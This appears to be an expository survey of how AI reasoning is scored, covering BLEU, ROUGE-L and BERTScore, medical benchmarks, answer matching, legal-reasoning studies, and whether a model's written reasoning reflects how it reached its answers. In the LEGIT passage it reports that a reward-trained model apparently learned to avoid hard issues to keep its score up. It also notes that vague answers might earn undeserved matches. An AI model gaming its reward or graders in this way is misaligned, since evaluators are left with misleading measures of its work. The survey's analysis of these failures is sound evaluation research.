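Exact match gives a response a score of 1 if it is identical to the reference and 0 otherwise, which suits option letters and numbers better than sentences.

Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, in *BLEU*, proposed a more forgiving score for machine translation in 2002. It counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. For each n from 1 to 4, the precision p_n is the share of the candidate text's n-grams that also occur in the reference. A word earns credit only as often as it occurs in the reference. Without that rule, "the the the the the the the" would get full marks against "The cat is on the mat", and with it the precision is 2/7. BLEU multiplies the geometric mean of the four precisions by a brevity penalty, BP:

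BLEU = BP × (p_1 × p_2 × p_3 × p_4)^(1/4)

BP is 1 if the candidate is longer than the reference. Otherwise it is e^(1 − r/c), where r is the length of the reference and c is the length of the candidate.

ROUGE-L, which Lin, in *ROUGE*, designed for summaries, looks for the longest common subsequence (LCS). This is the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If the reference has m words and the candidate has n, then:

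recall R = LCS / m
precision P = LCS / n
F = 2RP / (R + P) = 2 × LCS / (m + n)

This version weights recall and precision equally. Lin's general formula has a parameter that sets their relative weight, and the summarisation contests of the time used a setting that counted only recall. In Lin's example, the reference is "police killed the gunman". "Police kill the gunman" scores 0.75, and "the gunman kill police", which swaps killer and victim, still scores 0.5.

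*BERTScore* (2019) uses a language model called BERT to turn each word, or fragment of a word, into a list of numbers that reflects how the word is used in its sentence. The similarity between two words is the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is close to 1 for words with similar meanings. *Instructor-Worker Large Language Model System for Policy Recommendation* (2025), which uses the score to assess reports on air quality, gives the formulas. In words, they are:

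precision P = the average, over the candidate's words, of each word's highest similarity to any reference word
recall R = the average, over the reference's words, of each word's highest similarity to any candidate word
F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

BERTScore's developers found no configuration that was clearly best, and they recommend different underlying models for different languages. Published BERTScores are therefore comparable only if they were computed with the same underlying model.

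### A reversed recommendation that scores higher

Suppose the expert's ten-word reference for the woman with gout is "Do not start naproxen for the pain in her toe". One model leaves out "Do not", and another gives the right advice in different words.

| | Candidate | Words | Longest common subsequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed | Start naproxen for the pain in her toe. | 8 | start naproxen for the pain in her toe (8) |
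| Correct | Naproxen is unsafe for her, so choose another painkiller. | 9 | naproxen for her (3) |

The ROUGE-L arithmetic is:

Reversed: R = 8/10 = 0.80, P = 8/8 = 1.00, F = 16/18 = 0.89
Correct: R = 3/10 = 0.30, P = 3/9 = 0.33, F = 6/19 = 0.32

BLEU scores the reversed advice higher than the correct advice, by an even wider margin. Every run of up to four words in the reversed advice also occurs in the reference, so all four precisions are 1 and only the brevity penalty lowers the score, to e^(1 − 10/8) = 0.78. The correct advice shares no two-word run with the reference, so p_2 is 0, which makes its BLEU score 0. Both candidates score 0 on exact match.

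BERTScore would handle the paraphrase better, but the reversal would barely lower the score. Suppose each of the eight shared words has a match with similarity 1, and the best matches for the missing "do" and "not" have a similarity of only 0.5. Precision is then 1, recall is (8 + 2 × 0.5) / 10 = 0.9, and F1 is about 0.95. The real similarities would differ slightly because they depend on context, but two words in ten can't lower the average much.

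Papineni and colleagues state that BLEU needs to match human judgement only when averaged over a whole collection of texts. They expected errors on individual sentences to cancel out, because every system is scored the same way and the references come from translators with different styles. When they tested BLEU on translations from Chinese by three commercial programs and two people, it ranked the five in the same order as human judges did.

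If one model writes in the style of the references and another doesn't, averaging over more questions gives a more precise estimate of the unfair gap between their scores but doesn't remove it. Scores also depend on the number of references. One human translator scored 0.35 against four references and 0.26 against two.

### MedThink-Bench

Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models*, tested text-matching scores on medical explanations. They built MedThink-Bench, a set of 500 questions from ten public datasets, including MedQA and MedMCQA. Medical experts picked questions that require several steps of reasoning, in ten areas ranging from pathology to policy and ethics. Two physicians independently wrote a step-by-step rationale for each question, and a third settled any disagreement.

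Twelve models then answered the questions and explained their reasoning. They included general-purpose models, such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, and medical ones, such as MedGemma-27B. Experts graded each explanation by counting steps:

expert score = necessary steps that appear in the explanation / steps necessary to reach the answer

Zhou and colleagues compared these grades with five text-matching scores: BLEU, ROUGE-L, BERTScore, METEOR and BLEURT. METEOR also gives credit for synonyms, and BLEURT uses a model trained on human ratings. They also tested GPT-4o-mini as a judge, with and without the expert's rationale. Without the rationale, the judge had to estimate how many steps the question needed and how many the explanation contained. With the rationale, it received the expert's steps one at a time and decided whether the explanation supported each one.

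| Automatic score | Correlation with expert scores | Match with the experts' ranking of models (Kendall's tau) |
|---|---|---|
| Text matching | −0.17 to 0.45 | −0.39 to 0 |
| Judge without the rationale | 0.01 to 0.27 | 0.06 |
| Judge with the rationale | 0.68 to 0.87 | 0.88 |

Even the best text-matching score correlates weakly with the expert scores, at 0.45. It accounts for about a fifth of the variation in them (0.45² ≈ 0.20).

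Text-matching scores do worse at ranking the models. Kendall's tau is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Twelve models make 66 pairs. Assuming no ties, a tau of 0.88 means that the judge with the rationale ordered 62 pairs as the experts did and 4 the opposite way. A tau of −0.39 means that the worst text-matching score ordered 20 pairs as the experts did and 46 the opposite way, even after averaging over 500 questions.

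BERTScore can disagree badly with expert ratings. Med42-70B, the medical model that the experts rated lowest, had the highest BERTScore, 0.630. HuatuoGPT-o1-70B, which was among the three best at reasoning, had the lowest, 0.554. The twelve models' expert scores varied much more, from 0.453 to 0.759. Zhou and colleagues suggest that models tend to repeat the wording of the question, which makes a weak explanation resemble the reference.

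The judge without the rationale also distinguished poorly between models, scoring all of them between 0.82 and 0.91. Its scores were far higher than the experts' and nearly unrelated to them.

The judge's strong result when given the rationale partly reflects how the experts graded. According to one passage of the methods, the experts decided for themselves which steps a question needs. According to another, they checked whether each step of the written rationale was present, as the judge does. If they worked from the same list, the correlation shows that a model can check answers against an expert's list much as an expert would. That is useful, but it doesn't show that the model would detect a bad argument that the list doesn't cover.

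Text matching is also at a disadvantage when experts score explanations by counting the steps they cover. An explanation that covers every step gets an expert score of 1 however long it is, but if it is twice as long as the reference, its ROUGE-L precision can't exceed 0.5 and its F-score can't exceed 0.67. Some of the low correlations may therefore come from differences in length rather than from insensitivity to meaning.

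The judge with the rationale still made mistakes. On average, the experts rejected about 15% of the credit it gave, and it missed about 16% of what they accepted. In one case it gave credit for a line of thought that the model had abandoned. Scores also varied by judge. For the same explanations by Llama-3.3-70B, the larger judges gave average scores between 0.52 and 0.55, while three small Llama models gave averages between 0.70 and 0.89.

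Experts took about 62 hours, on average, to grade one model's explanations, while GPT-4o-mini took 52 minutes, or 1.4% of that time, and cost about $0.80. An earlier preprint by Zhou and colleagues gave a time only for a slower judge, HuatuoGPT-o1-70B, which took just over five hours, or about 8% of the experts' time. These figures exclude the work of writing 500 rationales, which physicians had to do first and which Zhou and colleagues give as the reason the benchmark isn't larger.

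### The best explanations and the worst answers

Puzzlingly, three models in MedThink-Bench also ranked in opposite orders on final-answer accuracy and expert-rated reasoning. o3 had the highest accuracy, at 0.692, compared with 0.490 for HuatuoGPT-o1-70B and 0.384 for MedGemma-27B. But experts rated MedGemma's reasoning highest, at 0.759, and o3's below that of both medical models.

Zhou and colleagues explain the mismatch by noting that a model may reason correctly part of the way and still pick the wrong option, or may reach the right one through a flawed argument. They found examples of both. For individual questions, correct answers correlated only moderately with high expert scores, at 0.44 on average.

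The published averages also set a minimum for the credit that experts gave to explanations that led to wrong answers. Even if every correct answer from MedGemma came with a perfect explanation, those answers would contribute only 0.384 to its average of 0.759. The other 0.375 must come from the 61.6% of questions that it got wrong, so its explanations for those questions averaged at least 0.375 / 0.616 = 0.61. That is higher than Med42-70B's average over all questions.

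This could mean that MedGemma usually reasons well and slips at the end. It could also mean that the scoring favours models that mention a lot. Take the gout patient again, and suppose the expert's rationale has five steps:

1. Her kidneys work at a quarter of normal capacity.
2. Naproxen could damage them further.
3. Colchicine would build up in her body.
4. Allopurinol does not treat the current attack.
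5. Prednisolone is therefore the best choice.

A model that writes "Prednisolone, because her kidneys are too weak for naproxen" covers steps 1, 2 and 5 and scores 0.6. Another model covers the first four steps at length, then recommends full-dose colchicine because the course is short. It scores 0.8, even though that dose could poison her.

The formula does not deduct marks for false steps or padding, so a longer explanation has more chances to earn credit and no risk of losing any. This may have hurt o3 in particular, because it does much of its reasoning in hidden text before it replies, and a short visible explanation could leave out steps the model had worked through. Comparing explanations of similar length, or deducting marks for false statements, would help separate better reasoning from fuller coverage.

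Part of the gap may also come from how Zhou and colleagues marked the answers. They used fixed text patterns to extract each model's final choice and then applied exact match, so a model can lose the mark for a correct choice if it states it in an unexpected form.

Leaked questions are a less likely cause of MedGemma's low accuracy. Zhou and colleagues looked for memorised questions by sampling 50 responses to each question and checking whether any were almost identical to the model's default response. The test flagged 25.2% of the questions for MedGemma, the highest rate of any model. On 200 questions that showed no sign of leakage, MedGemma's reasoning score hardly changed, but its accuracy fell noticeably. Leakage had therefore raised its accuracy, which makes the reversal more striking. They could not run the test on o3, which doesn't let users adjust the randomness of its responses,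 so leakage may have raised o3's accuracy as well.

The reversal is good evidence that a model can cover most of an expert's steps and still reach the wrong conclusion, but much weaker evidence that MedGemma reasons better than o3. A doctor treating a patient would have reason to prefer o3, which was right on 69% of these questions, to MedGemma, which was right on 38%, even if o3's explanations were less complete.

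### Reports on which text matching did better

Text matching doesn't always do as badly as it did on MedThink-Bench. *Bridging the Skill Gap in Clinical CBCT Interpretation with CBCTRepD* (Wu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a system that drafts radiology reports on three-dimensional X-ray scans of the teeth and jaws. Radiologists at three levels of experience wrote their own reports and also edited the system's drafts. Expert radiologists and dental clinicians then ranked and scored the results.

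The table gives the Spearman rank correlations between these judgements and the BLEU and ROUGE-L scores. The correlations are negative because a lower number is better on the experts' scales, so a more negative value means closer agreement.

| Expert judgement | Radiologists | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Preference between reports | −0.34 to −0.39 | −0.53 to −0.56 |
| Number of omissions | −0.45 to −0.48 | |
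| Number of incorrect statements | −0.32 to −0.36 | |
| Factual consistency | | −0.43 to −0.45 |
| Medical safety | | −0.45 to −0.48 |
| Usefulness in the clinic | | −0.48 to −0.49 |

Wu and colleagues seem undecided about these numbers. In their results section, they call BLEU and ROUGE-L useful stand-ins for preference and completeness, with experts still needed to judge safety and correctness. In their discussion, they describe the link with clinicians' ratings as relatively weak. Both descriptions are defensible, since a correlation of 0.56 is higher than any that text matching achieved on MedThink-Bench but still leaves more than two thirds of the variation unexplained.

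The system's unedited drafts scored higher than reports by radiologists of intermediate experience on both BLEU (0.30 against 0.23) and ROUGE-L (0.47 against 0.41). Yet expert radiologists rated the system's drafts less useful in the clinic (2.91 against 2.42, where lower is better). Wu and colleagues suspect that the system had learned the standard phrases of such reports, which raises the text score without ensuring that it has found the right problem in the right tooth. Averaging can't remove a consistent difference in style like this.

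Editing the system's drafts had a similar effect. It more than doubled the BLEU scores of novice radiologists and reduced their omissions. The number of incorrect statements fell in some dental specialties but rose slightly in others, which BLEU scores alone would not have shown.

Radiology reports probably suit text matching because they follow a fixed form and use a limited vocabulary, so two good reports on the same scan look alike. A good argument for a treatment can be written in many more ways. The study also included reports by novices, senior specialists and a machine, and a wide range of quality tends to make any correlation stronger. BLEU is therefore likely to be less useful to a hospital choosing between two good systems.

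*An Investigation of Evaluation Metrics for Automated Medical Note Generation* (Ben Abacha, Michalopoulos and colleagues, 2023) also found that the results depend on the type of text. It compared 21 automatic scores with expert annotations on seven datasets of clinical notes. For three of the datasets, annotators broke each note into individual facts and counted those that were correct, incorrect, invented or missing.

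Simple versions of ROUGE were among the scores that correlated best with factual accuracy on 54 full-length consultation notes. On 400 much shorter notes, a combination of several scores did best, with a correlation of 0.61 with factual accuracy and −0.71 with the rate of omissions. No score had a correlation stronger than −0.46 with invented facts on the short notes.

On the full-length notes, the recall versions of ROUGE tracked how many of the reference's facts a note contained, and the precision versions tracked how many invented facts it contained. This makes sense, because recall drops when a note omits something from the reference and precision drops when it adds something. A study that reports a single ROUGE figure therefore combines two kinds of error that may matter very differently to a patient.

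BERTScore also had trouble with long notes, because the models behind it can typically process only 512 words or word fragments at a time. In the largest collection, 31% of the summaries were longer than that, so Ben Abacha and colleagues had to split long notes into overlapping pieces to score them in full.

### Answer matching as a repair

Answer matching, in which a second model compares the response with the reference, should avoid the worst mistakes of counting shared words. If the reference is "Do not start naproxen", the second model should accept "Naproxen is unsafe for her" and reject "Start naproxen".

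Chandak and colleagues measured how well this works, beginning with Qwen2.5-7B's answers to the hardest problems in the mathematics dataset MATH. They graded these answers by several methods and compared each method's marks with those of the checking software. They measured agreement with Scott's pi, which is similar to Cohen's kappa.

| Grading method | Scott's pi |
|---|---|
| Answer matching by DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) | 0.98 |
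| Answer matching by Qwen3 (1.7 billion parameters) | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as a judge without the reference answer | 0.72 |
| Multiple choice, with the model assessing each option separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Multiple choice, taking the option the model finds most probable as a continuation | 0.07 |

Unlike kappa, Scott's pi estimates chance agreement from the average of the two graders' rates of marking answers correct, which makes it stricter when one grader is more lenient. If one grader marks 80% of answers correct, the other marks 50% correct, and they agree on 60% of the answers, kappa is 0.20 and pi is 0.12. Pi suits this comparison because multiple-choice grading is lenient in this way.

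A grader can estimate average accuracy correctly while misgrading individual answers. When the model assessed each option separately, its estimated accuracy was about 50%, close to the 52% that answer matching gave. But the pi of 0.43 shows that it often gave credit for the wrong questions.

A very small model that had a reference answer graded better than a model almost 400 times its size that did not. Chandak and colleagues say this is because checking an answer without a reference can be nearly as hard as solving the problem.

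Mathematical answers are easier to grade because they are short and exact. Chandak and colleagues studied answers in ordinary language, using questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 very difficult science questions. Two of the researchers graded by hand about 800 responses to each set from four leading models of the time. On both sets, the best matchers agreed with a human grader about as closely as the two humans agreed with each other, and even the small Qwen3-4B came near that level. Judges without the reference answer agreed less with the human graders, and multiple-choice scoring agreed less still. In more than 80% of their errors, the strongest judges accepted an answer that the humans had rejected.

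The human graders weren't specialists in all these subjects, so they too graded by comparing each response with the reference. The experiment therefore shows that models can do this comparison as well as people, but it didn't test whether the references were right or whether a specialist would have accepted an answer that differed from them.

Changing the grading method also changed the order of the 17 models that Chandak and colleagues ranked. GPT-4.1 Nano, GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku moved up when they had to write their answers. R1-Distill Llama 70B and Gemma-3 27B fell considerably on MMLU-Pro, and WizardLM 2 and Llama-4 Scout fell on GPQA-Diamond. Different matchers produced nearly the same ranking, which suggests that these changes don't depend on one particular grader. Nananukul and Kejriwal found that the order of general-purpose models changed much less on medical questions,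 so the size of the effect seems to depend on the models and the subject.

Answer matching need not cost more than multiple choice. Models often work out their own answer to a multiple-choice question, then start again when it isn't among the options, so they write more than they would for an open question. The shorter responses to open questions save roughly enough to cover the cost of the matcher.

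The method's main limit is that it needs questions with a single right answer. Chandak and colleagues had to discard more than half of the questions they considered, because they were too vague without their answer options or had several good answers. The remaining questions were mostly in science and engineering, and the number in law, psychology and history fell sharply. The discarded law questions may be the ones that matter most to a lawyer choosing a model. A benchmark could list several acceptable answers for each question, but for tasks such as summarising a document, Chandak and colleagues suggest using a judge with a rubric.

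They also didn't test whether a model could get undeserved matches, for example by giving a vague answer or several answers at once. A reply that recommends "prednisolone or colchicine" might count as a match for prednisolone, even though the doctor would still have to choose between the two drugs, which the question was meant to settle.

A matcher also does not assess the justification. In these experiments, models could reason in any way, but the grader assessed only the answer they marked as final.

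## Studies that grade the reasoning separately from the answer

Another approach is to mark the final answer and the written reasoning separately. If each can only be right or wrong, there are four combinations, shown here for the woman with gout.

| Answer | Reasoning | What the model might write | What it would mean in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Sound | Prednisolone, because naproxen could damage her kidneys further and full-dose colchicine would accumulate. | The doctor can check the reasons and act on them. |
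| Right | Unsound | Prednisolone, because it relieves the inflammation and also lowers her blood sugar. | She gets the right drug, but nobody watches for the rise in blood sugar that it causes. |
| Wrong | Sound | Her kidneys rule out naproxen and full-dose colchicine, and allopurinol does not treat an attack. The answer is B. | A doctor who reads the reasons will see that they contradict option B. Software that reads only the letter will not. |
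| Wrong | Unsound | Naproxen, because it is gentle on the kidneys. | The advice is dangerous, and the explanation may persuade someone to follow it. |

An exam gives the first two responses full marks and the last two nothing.

The average scores for answers and reasoning aren't enough to fill in such a table. Suppose a model gets 70% of answers right and reasons soundly on 70% of questions. These may be the same questions, or up to 30% of its responses may combine a right answer with unsound reasoning. If the averages differ, the difference is the minimum share of responses in which only the answer or only the reasoning is good. For example, if 80% of answers are right but only 50% of the reasoning is sound, at least 30% of responses must combine a right answer with unsound reasoning.

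### Right choices reached by wrong steps

*Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted ...?* (Song, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 300 school maths problems and 300 simple deduction problems, each in open, multiple-choice and true-or-false form. A program checked the final choice. Trained students read the steps and accepted the reasoning only if every step was correct.

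The last column of the table below shows the minimum share of mismatches that the two scores imply. In these two tests, the correct answer was always "Something else", the last option in the multiple-choice questions.

| Model and test | Right choice (%) | Sound reasoning (%) | Implied minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, deduction, "true" always correct | 99.3 | 30.7 | 69% right choice, wrong steps |
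| GPT-4o, deduction, "Something else" always correct | 83.7 | 41.8 | 42% right choice, wrong steps |
| GPT-3.5, maths, "Something else" always correct | 16.7 | 80.0 | 63% wrong choice, right steps |

Gemma scored 99.3% because it answered "true" to almost everything. When the correct answer was "false", it scored 19.0%. By contrast, GPT-3.5 usually worked out the right number but then failed to choose "Something else" when that number wasn't listed.

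Song and colleagues sorted the faulty responses into ten patterns, including three in which the final choice was right. In one, the model guessed before it reasoned. In another, it made a small error but picked the correct option because that was the closest to its result. In the third, it reached a wrong result that wasn't among the options, so it chose "Something else", which was correct. This third pattern could also occur in the medical experiments that replace the correct option with "None of the other answers".

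The models date from 2024 and the problems are far simpler than professional ones, so the percentages are weak evidence about current medical or legal models. Each student also marked different responses, so there is no measure of how well the graders agreed.

*Would an LLM Match into a Residency?*, a recent medical study, used a model judge, Llama-3.3-70B, to compare each model's reasons with physicians' published comments on individual options in the Spanish exam. The judge labelled each reason as the same as the physician's, different but valid, or wrong. Depending on the model, 13% to 38% of correct answers included at least one wrong reason for rejecting an option. The models, which included MedGemma-27B, were no less confident in these answers than in the others.

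A single bad reason counted against the whole question, and the judge also marked reasons wrong for being too vague. If each question had three rejected options and the errors were independent, bad reasons for 5% of rejected options would affect 14% of questions, and bad reasons for 15% would affect 39%. Most individual reasons were therefore probably acceptable, even for the worst model.

Studies that look only at wrong answers miss correct answers reached through bad reasoning. In *Medical reasoning in LLMs*, Moëll, Sand Aronsson and Akbar (2025) had a clinician review DeepSeek R1's reasoning on MedQA, but their analysis concentrates on the seven questions out of 100 that it got wrong. In one, the model correctly identified a blocked artery in a leg, its likely source and the urgency of restoring blood flow, then chose surgery when the expected next step was a blood thinner. Such cases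 help explain errors, but they don't show how many of the 93 correct answers rested on bad reasoning. *ClinEdge* (2026), a benchmark of difficult real cases, requires both a correct answer and sound reasoning. An expert fails any response that picks the correct option after misreading a scan or using a flawed method.

### Arguments marked against a court's judgment

In law, a published judgment provides both an outcome and an example of the reasoning behind it. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, used 30 recent European Court of Human Rights judgments on freedom of expression. In such cases the Court asks whether the state interfered with the applicant's expression and, if so, whether the interference had a basis in law, pursued a legitimate aim, and was necessary in a democratic society.

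GPT-5.4 received the Court's summary of the facts, along with the precedents the Court cited. It then wrote an assessment and predicted whether the Court had found a violation. The researchers tried three prompts: one gave no guidance on the legal test, one included the test's four steps as written out by an expert, and one had the model first work out the steps from the Court's own guide.

Three senior law students compared the results with the Court's assessment. They rated how comprehensively the model handled each step on a scale of 1 to 5, or gave 0 if the step was missing. Three language models acting as judges did the same. The table covers the 22 cases that the students rated.

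| Prompt | Comprehensiveness, students | Comprehensiveness, model judges | Accuracy of prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 3.95 | 3.61 | 0.82 |
| Expert's four steps | 4.45 | 4.13 | 0.77 |
| Court's guide | 4.22 | 4.00 | 0.77 |
| Always predict "violation" | – | – | 0.77 |

The Court found a violation in 17 of the 22 cases, so a program that always predicted "violation" would score 0.77. The two guided prompts matched that score, and the unguided one beat it by a single case. The accuracy figures therefore provide no evidence of legal skill. The reasoning scores do differ between prompts, and the students and the judges ranked the prompts in the same order.

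Across the 60 marked responses, the correlation between comprehensiveness and correct prediction was only 0.08. Raina and colleagues conclude that accuracy is a poor proxy for the quality of legal reasoning, but the study is too small to show that comprehensiveness and correct prediction are unrelated. The 60 responses come from only 22 cases, and even if they were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.2 to 0.3.

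The ratings were also noisy. The students' scores for comprehensiveness were within one point of each other 87% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.09. Like Cohen's kappa, alpha corrects for chance agreement, but it also works with more than two graders and with numerical scales. Raina and colleagues attribute the low alpha to ratings clustering at 4 and 5, which makes close agreement likely by chance. That explanation is fair, but ratings that barely distinguish one response from another could also fail to show a link with accuracy even if one exists.

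The three model judges agreed with each other better, with an alpha of 0.41, but their scores correlated only weakly with the students' average, at 0.16 to 0.33. Raina and colleagues call the judges reliable but not valid. The students' disagreement with each other limits how closely any judge could match their average, so the judges' errors only partly explain the weak correlations.

Individual cases show flaws in reasoning that an accuracy score misses. One case concerned photocopies and printouts sent to a Turkish prisoner. The Court accepted the restriction partly because staff could not reasonably check large amounts of loose paper for messages from outside. The model's assessments left out this point and scored 2 on the final step. In one assessment, the model also hedged on whether the restriction was lawful and never reached a conclusion, although a court must.

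### Trees of legal issues

A rating from 1 to 5 leaves much to the grader. Lee, On and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*, break the judgement into smaller yes-or-no questions. For their dataset, LEGIT, a model converted 24,406 Korean civil and administrative judgments into trees of legal issues, and the researchers corrected the 300 test cases by hand. They left out cases where the judge had discretion over the outcome. A simplified tree for a claim on an accident insurance policy looks like this:

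- Must the insurer pay?
  - Was the death an insured accident?
    - Was it sudden?
    - Was it fortuitous?
    - Did it have an external cause?

A model reads the facts and writes a reasoning trace, meaning the steps that lead to its prediction of the court's order. A grader then checks whether the trace raises each issue and resolves it as the court did. With N issues below the main claim, the score out of 10 is:

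score = 5 if the order is correct + 2 × (issues raised / N) + 3 × (issues resolved correctly / N)

Suppose the court dismissed the claim because the cause of death wasn't external. One trace predicts the dismissal but includes only the finding that the death wasn't an insured accident, so it raises and resolves one of the four issues. Another raises all four but gets the cause wrong, and therefore also gets the insured-accident question and the final order wrong.

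First trace: 5 + 2 × 1/4 + 3 × 1/4 = 6.25
Second trace: 0 + 2 × 4/4 + 3 × 2/4 = 3.50

The thin trace gets the higher total because half the points depend on the order. The separate parts of the score are more useful to a lawyer who wants help finding the issues. In the real case behind this example, o3 raised the question of an external cause but weighed the evidence poorly and wrongly concluded from a paramedic's report that the man had choked. EXAONE-3.5-7.8B, a smaller model, lacked knowledge of the legal test and never listed its three conditions.

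When Lee and colleagues trained a small Gemma model with the LEGIT score as its reward, the separate marks showed that it got more orders and issues right but raised fewer issues. They suggest that the model learned to avoid subtle issues that might lead it to the wrong order. By contrast, supplying relevant statutes and precedents improved all three marks.

Two groups of licensed lawyers marked the same responses to 44 cases, which contained 300 issues, and the alpha between their LEGIT scores was 0.87. The alpha between the lawyers and the model judges was 0.20 for Gemma-3-4B, 0.53 for Gemma-3-12B, and between 0.62 and 0.74 for the other judges from OpenAI and Google. The smallest judges are therefore unsuitable even with a detailed list. Gemini-2.0-Flash, the judge that Lee and colleagues examined most closely, was mainly wrong by being too lenient, giving credit for legal concepts that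 were similar to the right one but not the same.

The lawyers' alpha is far higher than the 0.09 among the students in the Human Rights Court study, but this doesn't show that Korean lawyers are better graders than Danish law students. It is easier to agree on whether a trace mentions a listed issue than on whether an argument deserves a 4 or a 5. The responses in LEGIT also came from 12 models of very different ability, and half of each score depended on the order, which is easy to check.

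The studies also differ on whether good reasoning goes with correct outcomes. In LEGIT, traces that raised and resolved more issues were much more likely to predict the right order, which Lee and colleagues take as a sign that better reasoning causes better predictions. Some of the link follows from how they define good reasoning, because an issue counts as resolved only if the conclusion matches the court's, and those conclusions largely determine the order. Raina and colleagues measured comprehensiveness, and a response can be comprehensive but reach the opposite conclusion, so the two results can both be right.

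### Law exams with professors' answers

*LEXam* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) contains 4,696 multiple-choice questions and 2,841 open ones, taken from 340 law exams in 116 courses at the University of Zurich. Each open question has a reference answer and guidance on the expected reasoning, such as which issues to spot, which rules to recall and how to apply them.

Fan and colleagues chose model judges over text-matching scores. Two researchers with doctoral-level legal training wrote the judges' instructions. Under these instructions, a judge must follow the structure of the professor's answer and deduct marks for errors such as invented citations.

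GPT-4o, Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3 each grade every response, and the lowest score counts. This limits the effect of one judge being too generous, including towards a model from its own developer. Fan and colleagues tested candidate judges against human experts and found that most small models failed on their own, but that an ensemble of Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3 was good enough to replace a human grader.

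GPT-5 had the highest average on the open questions, at 70.20 out of 100. The students' original marks weren't available, so the score doesn't show whether GPT-5 would have passed. Each response also received a single overall score, so one that identifies the right statute but misapplies it may get the same mark as one that carefully applies the wrong statute, although a lawyer would have to correct the two errors differently.

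### Explanations that use experts' criteria

Court judgments and model answers provide a separate standard for each case, which takes a lot of work to produce in fields that don't publish them. *T-FIX* (Havaldar, You and colleagues, 2026) instead uses one list of criteria for each task. It covers seven tasks in cosmology, psychology and medicine, such as predicting whether a patient will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A model searched the literature for features that matter to each task, and experts then removed, added and revised items. One item on the sepsis list is an age over 65.

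GPT-5-mini then scores each explanation in three stages:

1. It splits the explanation into separate claims.
2. It discards claims that the input doesn't support or that don't help explain the prediction, and groups the rest by criterion.
3. It labels how well each group reflects its criterion: complete (1 point), partial (0.5) or none (0).

Each claim gets the highest score of any group it belongs to, or 0 if it was discarded. The final score is the average over all claims, so an explanation whose four claims score 1, 1, 0.5 and 0 gets 0.625.

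Unlike MedThink-Bench, T-FIX penalises padding but not omission. An explanation that said only "The patient is at risk because she is 72" could score a perfect 1, even if her blood pressure had collapsed.

When asked only to explain its answer, GPT-5.2-Pro scored about 0.90 on maps of matter in the universe and on emotions in online comments, but 0.54 on predicting cardiac arrest and 0.43 on sepsis. Telling models to question their own reasoning usually lowered their scores. These figures suggest that GPT-5.2-Pro's explanations of sepsis contain much that doctors would consider irrelevant. They don't prove that the model reasons better about cosmology than about medicine, because the criteria differ between tasks.

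Havaldar and colleagues found that explanation scores mostly had a weak or statistically insignificant correlation with accuracy. In several studies, including this one and the one that found the reversal on MedThink-Bench, a good answer score did not guarantee a good reasoning score. Havaldar and colleagues' check on their scoring method was small. Machine-learning PhD students trained by the experts annotated 35 explanations, and the experts reviewed 10 to 20 claims for each task and mostly agreed with the labels.

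### Final diagnoses and the steps before them

Researchers can also test the steps of a professional's work directly, without grading an explanation. In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on 29 published cases in stages. The models first had to give a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain the symptoms. For a patient with a painful red toe, the list should include an infected joint as well as gout, because a steroid given for gout could make an infection worse. Later questions covered tests, the final diagnosis and treatment.

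*AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, an announcement from Mass General Brigham, the hospital group behind the study, reports that every model was more than 90% accurate on the final diagnosis. But every model had a failure rate above 80% on the differential diagnosis, according to the medical news service HealthDay (2026).

The 80% failure rate sounds worse than it is because Rao and colleagues counted a response as a failure unless it included every correct option and no incorrect ones. Suppose a question lists eight conditions and a model has an 80% chance of judging each one correctly, independently of the others. It would get all eight right only about 17% of the time (0.8^8) and fail the other 83%. Differential diagnosis was still a clear weakness on ordinary accuracy, about 21 percentage points below final diagnosis.

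Rao and colleagues argue that models settle on a single answer too early, when a physician would keep several possibilities open. That may be true, but the failure rate isn't enough to confirm it, because listing too many conditions counts as a failure just as listing too few does.

They also propose a combined score, PrIME-LLM, to reward balanced performance. It plots accuracy at five kinds of question on a five-sided chart and divides the area of the resulting shape by the largest possible area. If the five accuracies are a, b, c, d and e, in order around the chart, the score is:

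PrIME-LLM = (ab + bc + cd + de + ea) / 5

Rao and colleagues' score multiplies accuracies together, so a model with 80% accuracy throughout scores 0.64, and one with 88% scores 0.77. The published scores run from 0.64 to 0.78, while overall accuracy runs from 0.81 to 0.90. Most of the wider spread comes from the multiplication, though Rao and colleagues present it as a sign that their score shows gaps that accuracy doesn't. The two measures rank the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.98.

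Medical students graded the responses, one student per response. The researchers left optional reasoning settings off, so the results may understate what the models can do. Susana Manso García, a general practitioner, points out in Science Media Centre Spain's *AI models are still not reliable for unsupervised medical diagnosis* (2026) that the models may have seen the public cases in training and that few others have validated the new score. No physicians took the test, so the study doesn't show how many complete lists a doctor would produce.

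The staged design still has an advantage over grading explanations. A missing diagnosis is an error regardless of the model's explanation, and it matters to the patient because doctors don't order tests for conditions they haven't considered.

### Whether the written reasoning produced the answer

McKinney and colleagues describe experiments suggesting that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. Moëll and colleagues nevertheless see DeepSeek R1's visible reasoning as a solution to the "black box" problem, the difficulty of knowing why a model gave an answer.

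With some commercial models, much of the reasoning isn't visible. In the Human Rights Court study, GPT-5.4 used an average of 1,700 to 3,550 tokens (words or fragments of words) of hidden reasoning per case, depending on the prompt. OpenAI charges for this text but provides at most a summary, which was empty for half of the unguided responses. Raina and colleagues therefore graded only the finished assessment and compared the hidden reasoning to the notes a student makes during an exam.

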